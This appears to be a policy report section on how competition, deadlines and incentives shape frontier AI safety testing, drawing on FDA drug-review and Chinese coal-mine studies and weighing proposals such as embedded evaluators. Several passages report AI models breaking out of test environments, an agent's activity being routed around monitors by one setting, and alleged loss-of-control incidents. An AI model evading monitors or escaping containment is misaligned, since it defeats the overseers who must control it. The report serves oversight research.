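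By November OpenAI had made some of this routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and OpenAI tests the closed environment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases but doesn't say by how much.

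Anthropic was slower to change course in public. On 19 August Constantin reported that the company saw no need to pause. Twelve days later Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Stopping the evaluations reduced testing, as did OpenAI's 11-day stop. That was probably sensible while the tests themselves were leading to break-ins, but it means that a safety pause is not the same as a longer testing window.

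On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Mathur reports that training will start in January instead of November. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

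Anthropic's February rule may not have required this delay. With rivals so close behind, the company could have argued that it lacked a significant lead and carried on. Its conduct in November was more cautious than its written policy, which is a reason not to judge developers by their frameworks alone. This gap between conduct and policy also means that a future chief executive could reverse the decision without breaking a promise.

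The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This gives it time to test the model before internal use, where the European rules are least clear. The wait includes ten working days, half of the 20 that the European Code gives as an example. Scripps News also says that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, but this is less firmly reported than the training delay, and the article says the company kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

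Neither company has published a longer window for outside testers, so it is still unknown whether the next tester will have four days with a new model or four weeks. OpenAI did sign agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these give less access than Altman had promised. The pauses are strong evidence that both companies put more time and people into safety in late 2026.

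### The causes that testers and developers name

Competition is the most common explanation. Accounts of the Financial Times report describe OpenAI as hurrying to keep its lead over companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI itself cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

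Companies have an incentive to give this explanation, since it presents their own decision as a problem for governments to solve. But their employees and outside testers give it too, and some of them risked their jobs or their access by doing so. The pauses are also consistent with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after a series of public incidents affected their main rivals, when caution probably put them at less of a commercial disadvantage than usual.

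Testers also blame cost and their dependence on developers. Chan attributes short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to one underlying problem, that companies choose whether to let outsiders in. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator who asks for three more weeks, or publishes an embarrassing result, may not get the next model. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that questions about evaluators' independence and the maturity of their methods have grown as OpenAI and Anthropic use them more.

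The cuts to testing at OpenAI are consistent with both competition and rising costs. City AM's account of less rigorous biological testing and OpenAI's emphasis on automation suggest that OpenAI cut expensive tests first, which would make sense if costs were the cause. But a company rushing to compete would also cut those tests first, because expensive tests are often slow.

Investor pressure is a less convincing cause so far. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, and Scripps News describes pressure from Wall Street on its safety values. Yet 11 days after the listing, the company announced its delay and admitted that delays were costly. Anthropic already had the money by then, so the announcement may not show that investors have little influence. Better evidence would be what the company told investors beforehand and whether it keeps to the delay after a bad quarter.

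None of these accounts gives a national growth target as a reason for shorter tests, though several describe rivalry between countries. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let the other country take the lead, in their case China. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the petition, compares the race to the Manhattan Project and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the November proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also says governments see advanced AI as important to economic competitiveness.

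Even without a formal growth target, a government has a reason to dislike delays if its voters hold shares that depend on AI. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth is in the same shares. It presents this as an obstacle to an industry-wide slowdown, but does not report that any official asked a company to shorten a test. Governments also raise the price of testing slightly, since Canal says that Russia and North Korea bid for the same unpublished software flaws that he would need for a harder benchmark.

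Accounts of testing time don't mention growth targets, but this is only weak evidence that the targets have no effect. Nearly every account concerns American developers, and the United States has no target of the South Korean or Chinese kind. A tester at OpenAI would see a launch date change but might never learn whether government pressure or competition had caused it. A link would be easier to find at South Korean and Chinese developers, but they have published little about their testing.

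## What output targets and deadlines did to safety in other industries

Testers can report that an AI developer gave them less time, but they can't show how much it would have given them without competition or government pressure. Researchers have had better evidence in medicine and coal mining, where a government introduced a deadline or changed who was responsible for safety on a known date, and there are records of the harm. They can therefore compare similar cases with and without the pressure, which no study of AI testing appears to have done.

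### Deadlines for drug reviews

For the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding on a new drug. That year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for quicker decisions. The FDA had to review nine out of ten drugs on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12-month limit to ten months in 1997. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

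The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. Under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadline, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 and, after Congress moved the deadline, in month 10, though the fall after month 10 was small enough to be due to chance.

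It is harder to show that the hurried decisions were worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tried to do so in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* by comparing drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it was later withdrawn or given a new black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label. They found such problems in 14 per cent of the deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the others.

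The FDA said it could not replicate these numbers. A deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, few other drugs would be available for comparison. The two sides may have counted from different dates, because a drug the FDA sends back gets a new deadline when its maker resubmits it.

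Carpenter published corrected figures within months, along with his raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the new figures, 15 per cent of 88 deadline drugs had serious problems, against 5 per cent of 226 others. The rate for deadline drugs was now three times that for the others, down from nearly five times before the correction.

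Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A simple calculation puts the difference between the groups at 2 to 18 percentage points. If four of the 13 deadline drugs turned out to have had no serious problem, the difference would no longer be statistically significant, so an argument over four or five warnings mattered.

The 2012 paper went further by adjusting for each drug's disease, priority status, novelty and year, and for its maker's experience. It covered 337 drugs and counted those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline:

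| Later event | Deadline drugs compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |

The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper. The effect on withdrawals could be anywhere from 1.5 to 32, so the estimate is too imprecise to use as a number.

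The FDA's side also disputed this version. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the errors and controlled for those variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had an interest in defending the agency, and Carpenter had an interest in defending his own earlier result.

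The objection is plausible because reviewers may take until the deadline over drugs they have doubts about, and those drugs would be more likely to cause trouble whenever reviewers approved them. Carpenter and colleagues matched deadline drugs with similar ones to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. A later literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the finding as suggesting "a potential link", which seems about right. The deadlines changed when drugs were approved, and may have made some approvals less safe.

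### Speed or the last minute

If hurried decisions did cause harm, it matters whether the whole review was short or only its end was rushed. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a finding that drugs given priority review were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval, which could mean that short reviews miss things. But it also reports that priority drugs offered patients a much larger median health gain, so accepting more uncertainty about them might have been worthwhile.

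In the 2012 analysis, priority status made no significant difference once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for approval near the deadline. They suspect the damage happened in the final weeks, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels at the end. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. There is weaker evidence that this was worse in the last two months, as the effect was significant in only one of two models.

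The deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Patients got some drugs earlier, and the fees paid for more reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues accept this possibility, but they argue that some of the harm fell on patients, whose advocates had campaigned for faster approval.

Their explanation for the rush is close to the multitask argument. When an agency misses a deadline, the failure is obvious immediately and the penalty follows quickly, but a poor decision may take years to come to light, and it may never be clear that haste caused it.

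### Coal mines and the officials who supervised them

China's government changed who supervised safety in the country's coal mines, which were extremely dangerous. In 2007 China produced 41 per cent of the world's coal and at least 3,598 people died in its mines, while the United States produced 19 per cent and 34 people died. China had nearly 50 times as many deaths per tonne as the United States.

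In March 1998 China's central government handed management of the main state coal mines to the provinces. In February 2001 it took safety supervision back and gave it to a new national body. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011), a draft of a later journal article, uses provincial data from 1995 to 2005 to compare the three years of provincial control with the years on either side. Death rates rose sharply under provincial control.

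They explain the rise with a model of collusion. A mine can produce coal safely, or use a cheaper method that sometimes causes accidents. To use the cheaper method, it bribes a local official to overlook the danger. The official also benefits from the mine's output through the province's share of the tax. If an accident comes to light, the mine pays a fine and the official loses his career.

For both the mine and the province, the expected punishment depends on the chance of an accident multiplied by the chance of detection. If the dangerous method causes an accident 1 per cent of the time and half of all accidents lead to punishment, the fine would have to be 200 times what the mine saves to deter it. A province has more reason to collude if it keeps a larger share of the tax, and less if its press is more active.

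Some of the cases Jia and Nie describe fit this closely. Before an explosion killed 32 miners in Henan in 2010, gas levels had been above the limit for 22 hours and managers had ignored the warning. When 81 miners drowned in Guangxi in July 2001, local officials helped the owner hide the accident. The county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

All the provinces gained control in the same year, so something else that happened across China between 1998 and 2000 could have raised the death rate. Jia and Nie therefore also compared provinces with one another. They collected the biographies of 71 vice-governors responsible for industrial safety, and assumed that officials born in the province would find it easier to make secret agreements there. During the years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces with a native vice-governor.

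This is better evidence, since a national trend would not obviously affect natives' provinces more. Jia and Nie found no sign that the government had sent natives to provinces that were already more dangerous. If natives were also better at hiding deaths, the true gap might be larger. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), keeps the main conclusion but is more cautious than the draft, describing decentralisation as correlated with higher death rates.

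The draft also found that death rates tended to be lower when production was higher, with a correlation of about −0.3. This doesn't prove that pressure for output is harmless, because better-equipped mines may both produce more coal and lose fewer workers. But it does suggest that output alone was not the problem, and that it mattered more whether the people checking the mines gained from not intervening.

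The return to central supervision is also a fairly good example of a safety arrangement that worked under pressure to produce. Mines could still earn more by neglecting safety, yet death rates were lower under national supervision than under provincial supervision. The Guangxi disaster happened five months after the change, so central supervision didn't end collusion everywhere.

### What officials gain from growth

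Jia and Nie measured the effect of moving control, not the effect of a growth target. Other studies, cited in *Promotion incentives in the public sector* (2015), found that provincial and city officials in China were more likely to be promoted if their economies grew quickly. The paper warns that these studies don't clearly show whether officials work harder for growth because it is rewarded or the system promotes people who were already more able.

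Shi and Xi (2016), in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy*, look at competition between officials more directly. Leaders of cities in the same province compete for the same promotions. Shi and Xi found that deaths in a city's mining disasters tended to rise and fall with those in other cities in its province, but not with those in nearby cities across the provincial border, which presumably had similar geology.

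If competition explains the pattern, how much effort an official puts into safety depends on how well his rivals are doing on safety. He has some reason to avoid being the worst, but little reason to be much safer than they are. Provincial inspection campaigns could also produce part of the pattern, since they would affect every city in the province at once.

Neither study tests how changing the growth target affects safety, which would be the closest parallel to a national AI programme. Each step from target to promotion to neglected safety is plausible, but the studies measured different parts of this chain in different places.

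### Ceilings on accidental deaths

China later tried rewarding officials for safety itself. From 2004 the central government gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and exceeding one could hurt an official's chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) studies the results.

They found a sharp break in the reported numbers at the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 100 deaths. Officials can make roads and factories safer, but they can't control accidents precisely enough to finish the year on 99 instead of 101. If everyone reported honestly, totals just above the ceiling should be nearly as common as totals just below it. When the totals just above it are largely missing, the most likely reason is that someone changed the count, for example by leaving out a death or recording it under another heading.

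Some of the improvement may have been real. Provinces that extended the safety incentives to city officials reported larger falls in accidental deaths. But those officials also had more reason to hide deaths, so the reported fall can't show how much safer people were. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors should expect them both to make things safer and to manipulate the measure.

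Deaths are about as clear an outcome as a government can count, yet officials still seem to have falsified the figures. This weakens the case that governments can correct a growth target by adding a safety target.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI has no good equivalent of a death count or a drug withdrawal. The harms that worry testers most are rare, and some have never happened. Carpenter's comparison can only just detect a difference, because serious problems affected 5 per cent of one group of drugs and 15 per cent of the other. By a standard formula, researchers need about 140 drugs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large. If the rates were ten times lower, at 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, they would need about 1,550 in each. Frontier developers have released far fewer models than that.

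Waiting for more evidence does not help much either. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research showing that only half of new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's launch. Developers usually replace a frontier model within about a year, so they would have released several more models before anyone had measured the harm from a rushed test.

The quality of a safety test is also hard to see. The FDA keeps records of when it received and approved each drug, whether a committee met, and what the label said, but AI testing has no comparable public record. The effect sizes in these studies therefore don't provide a basis for estimating how much a growth target would increase the risk from AI.

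The method for finding a deadline effect transfers to AI much better, because researchers saw the pile-up of drug approvals from dates alone. They could look for the same pattern in AI if developers published the dates of their tests and releases. In South Korea, for example, they could check whether teams rush to finish their tests before the ministry's February evaluation. But as the drug dispute shows, a cluster of releases before a deadline would prove only that the deadline affected timing, not that the tests were worse.

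AI developers may feel a deadline more strongly than the FDA did. The agency could meet its deadline by rejecting a drug, and it had no stake in the drug's sales. A developer can't meet a launch date by deciding not to launch, and it usually both tests the model and sells it. But a developer can keep testing after release and change the safeguards on a model it hosts, whereas a drug review ends with approval.

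It also matters whether a time limit is a maximum or a minimum. Testers working under a maximum, such as the FDA's deadline or the 30 days in the American executive order, have to stop or rush whatever remains at the end. If the limit is a minimum, such as the 20 business days that the European Code suggests, a developer in a hurry would be more likely to finish just after that period ends. The final days deserve attention in both cases, because testers then interpret unexpected results and write the advice that others rely on.

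The coal study suggests that danger is greater when the officials who check companies gain from their output, even if nobody orders a company to cut corners. South Korea's science ministry is in a similar position, as both promoter and supervisor. The comparison is imperfect because bribery is central to Jia and Nie's explanation, and there is no evidence of it in the Korean programme. Even without bribery, though, a minister who needs the programme to succeed could be slow to look for problems.

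Their calculation about punishment is more worrying for AI than for coal, because a frontier AI accident may be less likely than a mine explosion and harder to trace to a skipped test. A fine would therefore have to be enormous to deter a company that considered only its own costs. Publicity may provide some of the deterrence instead. Jia and Nie found lower death rates in provinces with more newspapers per person, although they call this result very preliminary.

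Death ceilings closely resemble tests with a pass mark, such as the 90 per cent in China's standard for chatbots. If officials published the scores, researchers could check whether there were many results of 90 or 91 per cent and hardly any of 88 or 89. Such a gap should be easy to see because so many companies register chatbots. It would be much harder to find among the handful of frontier models that come close to a danger threshold.

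A gap at the pass mark would also need careful interpretation. A company that scores 88 per cent can retrain its model and retake the test, as the rule intends, whereas officials who had to meet a death ceiling had no honest way to bring the total back down. To check whether the model had improved or only its score had, testers would have to try it on questions the company had never seen.

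## Proposals for tying public support to safety testing

Safety rules attached to AI funding could be gamed, as China's limits on accidental deaths seem to have been. Four kinds of proposal would give governments or outsiders more influence over developers' safety work, and each could be gamed in its own way.

| Proposal | Who decides | What the developer must do | Main cost | How it could fail |
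|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on public support | the ministry, fund or agency that pays | give testers enough time and access before release | later releases, plus compute and staff for tests | large developers refuse the support, or officials waive the condition |
| Embedded evaluators | so far, mostly the developer | open its systems, records and staff to outsiders | staff time, risk to trade secrets | the company picks the evaluators and limits what they see |
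| Minimum share of compute for safety | a regulator | take compute from customers or capability research | worse service or slower progress | the developer relabels other work as safety |
| Public or joint project | one government or several | join the project or compete with it | billions of dollars a year | power becomes concentrated, rivals respond and outsiders lose access |

### Conditions on compute, equity and contracts

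A government could give a developer chips, investment or a contract in return for a promise about safety testing, such as spending 20 business days on it before each release or giving an external evaluator access. The published terms of Britain's Sovereign AI grants, South Korea's contest and Chongqing's compute vouchers don't appear to include such a promise, though individual agreements and programmes elsewhere may. The European Union gets a similar result through the AI Act.

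Testing could require little compute. If Sovereign AI added 5 per cent to each grant of 1 million GPU hours and reserved it for tests, each start-up would have 50,000 hours for testing, enough to run 1,000 GPUs for about two days. The fund could then support 20 companies with the compute that would otherwise support 21.

The time needed for testing is a greater burden. In South Korea's contest, a 28-day testing window would take up about 15 per cent of each six-month round. A team that stopped to test would be judged on an older model than a team that kept training. The ministry could remove this disadvantage by requiring every team to submit its finished model 28 days before scoring.

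A testing condition also needs a penalty that the government can still apply when testing is due. A fund can't take back GPU hours that a start-up has already used, so it would have to withhold some until the testers had finished. Owning shares in the start-up gives a government influence for longer, but also a financial interest in an early release.

The largest developers could refuse public support that requires safety testing. Anthropic's defence contract was small next to its revenue, so the threat of losing it would probably not lead to much testing. Smaller companies have more reason to accept, but the requirement has no effect on a company that would have run the same tests anyway.

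Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a condition on something that even the largest developers need. A company could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run only if it accepted government oversight, which would become stricter over time:

1. The company tells the government about a large training run in advance. Later, it may have to show that the run is safe and wait for approval.
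2. It protects its models against theft, with help from the security services if necessary.
3. Data centres report how they use their chips, and auditors check. An auditor could send coded challenges to random chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with a secret training run.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model, and a regulator can require more tests or safeguards before release.

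Belfield would apply the same idea to countries. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check national rules, and countries without approved rules couldn't import advanced chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear-related good under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. G42 accepted such terms to get American chips, which suggests that other buyers would too.

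The plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites let developers manage without huge clusters, and smuggling would also weaken it. The plan also needs a government willing to refuse chips to its own leading companies. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order required developers to report large training runs and the results of some safety tests. Belfield saw such rules as a base to build on, but the United States revoked the order in January 2025.

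### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has much the same access to a developer's systems, documents and staff as an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with "ongoing access", and Sam Altman, after the news of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Neither made the promise in return for public support.

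Earlier trials suggest that this access can help testers find flaws they would otherwise miss. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, it found that changing a single software setting could route an AI agent's activity around the monitors. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. A tester who could only send questions to the finished model would have had little chance of finding it.

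METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, had more trouble at OpenAI that summer. They planned to spend two days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six. They couldn't query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends terms for a permanent arrangement. The table compares these terms with METR's access at Anthropic, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and with the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Some details of Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz.

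| | Recommended | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | continuous | "ongoing access" promised | four months |
| Team | enough expertise for each area | six people | six people |
| Access | equal to staff who do similar work | close to that of internal risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | limited to an agreed scope |
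| Publication | detailed reports at least every three months | no company veto over findings on risk | two reports |
| Redactions | narrow, and never because a finding is unfavourable | narrow, and METR can question them publicly | can cover evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the recommended terms, but its other partnerships are more limited. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

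OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's four assessors. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work.

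Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

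Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But if an employee told Apollo that managers had shortened a test to meet a launch date, Apollo might struggle to publish this without documents. Such evidence would help show whether commercial or government pressure affects testing.

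Embedded assessments need not delay a launch, because evaluators can study a model while the developer is still training it. The developer has to vet, supervise and equip the evaluators, and accept some risk to its trade secrets. Skilled people may be harder to find, since few organisations can do this work, and those that do it may have to cut back on pre-release tests.

Other industries already accept permanent inspectors. US regulators station at least two at each nuclear power plant and keep staff at the country's largest banks. Familiarity can make inspectors less critical, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. It also proposes letting evaluators take serious problems to the company's board and, if the board fails to act, to a government body.

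Independence is harder to protect while companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but evaluators without shares may still want to be invited back. A government could choose the evaluators itself and make their access a condition of public support. It could also require independent checks by law. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

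Legal risk could also make developers less open. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and courts might order the release of an evaluator's records too. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company defending itself against such claims has a reason to limit what outsiders write down.

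### A minimum share of compute

In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily promised compute for safety research, but the safety team reportedly never received it. A regulator could instead require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capability research.

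The model has one developer, which starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when AI far outperforms top human experts. It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, K is total compute, φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F is as a researcher, and ε is how strongly progress responds to compute. In the main scenario ε is 0.5, so halving x slows progress by about 29 per cent. With the starting split, the developer reaches F = 1 in 18 months.

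Danger builds up with each month that a capable model exists and with each gain in capability, no matter how slow the gain. Safety research adds to knowledge that reduces all later danger, so earlier research reduces more of it.

Taking compute from customers keeps new capabilities on schedule but reduces the service customers get. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability, but the world also spends longer with each dangerous model and customers wait longer for better ones. Gan compares the two sources by how much service customers lose. The main scenario limits that loss to 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and limits delays to 12 months.

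Who should give up compute for safety depends on what happens to the research chips after F reaches 1. If customers can then use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute, they should give up the extra compute for safety. If they can use less, capability research should contribute too. In the model, customers would have 95 per cent if every research chip could switch to serving them, and 45 per cent if none could.

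The answer also changes if capability research takes more than 64 per cent of compute at the start. Gan reports that one frontier developer, according to its 2026 accounts, spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research would be the cheaper source even if all its chips could later be used to serve customers.

In the main scenario, taking compute from customers and concentrating the safety work early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent is an input, based on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, and the equations produce the 51 per cent from it, so neither number is a forecast. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the result is 14 per cent.

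By a simple calculation, accumulated danger falls by a little under half in both cases. The drop looks much larger in the first case mainly because Gan assumed more danger to begin with. Both reductions also depend on assumptions about how much safety research can achieve.

Suppose the developer takes a steady share from its customers, and their benefit rises with the square root of the compute they get, as in Gan's main scenario. Losing 11.5 per cent of their service would then free about 10 per cent of the developer's compute and raise the safety share from 5 to about 15 per cent.

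A growth target could influence the choice between the two sources. Officials would have a reason to protect customers' compute if they were judged on adoption, or capability research if they were judged on their country's rank. This is an inference, since Gan's model has no such targets.

A minimum share of compute for safety research would be hard to enforce. Cloud companies can see whether chips are training a model or answering users, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and also make the product more useful. A developer told to triple its safety share could count this kind of work as safety research and change very little.

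Gan finds that committing to a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. Even if a developer really spent 15 per cent on safety, that wouldn't guarantee longer tests, because it could spend it all on research into making future models safer and still give testers only four days with the current one.

### A public or joint project

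The most ambitious proposals would move frontier development into a public project. Replacing several competing developers with one project would remove the pressure to hurry to beat rivals. Governments could also help protect the models from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that stopping well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights may be impossible without government help.

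Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, expand if that went well, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by one state or a few large companies. Access to scarce chips would be the main reason to join. The race between developers would end only once the partnership had absorbed the other projects, and companies far ahead would have the most reason to resist that step.

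The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues has no such step. It proposes that mid-sized economies pool their compute, researchers and data to build frontier models. The projected cost of a leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster rises from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The 2028 cluster alone would cost nearly twice the public money the EU expects for all seven of its gigafactories. The blueprint also assumed that the EU would have five gigafactories by 2027, which is now unlikely.

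Abecassis and colleagues base their case mainly on sovereignty. A country that relies on foreign models could lose access to them, but it could fall behind if it avoids them. They address safety mostly by arguing that important industries need reliable AI before they can use it widely, and that these countries are well placed to supply it.

Such a partnership could make the race worse. It aims to reach the frontier and perhaps overtake it, so it differs from the cautious public entrant in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It might replace several national champions, but according to the blueprint, those would stay behind the frontier anyway. If that is right, the partnership would add a serious competitor without removing one.

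A single project would also give whoever controlled it a great deal of power. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether there should be one, and warns that a careless version could be worse for national security than leaving development to companies. The proposed protections include a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, and plans for responding to a power grab from within. Such a board would need strong protection from the president, given how quickly the government fired the director of its AI testing centre.

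Rival states might speed up their own programmes, or respond with sabotage or military threats as the project neared its goal. A US congressional commission has already urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing" towards AGI. A project with that purpose would end competition between American companies but could intensify it between countries. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to be willing to give up the race if it can't make the technology safe, and to develop ways of verifying an international agreement to limit AI.

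Safety would then depend heavily on reporting inside the project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Staff could raise concerns through a representative who would not reveal their names. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

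In all these checks, the government would judge the safety of models it had built. Evidence from Chinese coal mines suggests that this is risky when the officials in charge benefit from output. Outside testers would probably learn less than they do now. The White House kept even its voluntary testing framework secret, and it would have more reason for secrecy about a project of military importance.

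A joint project might keep some outside scrutiny, because each member would have a reason to check how the others spent its money. For example, a country that paid for a tenth of the chips could ask for the test results before it paid for more.
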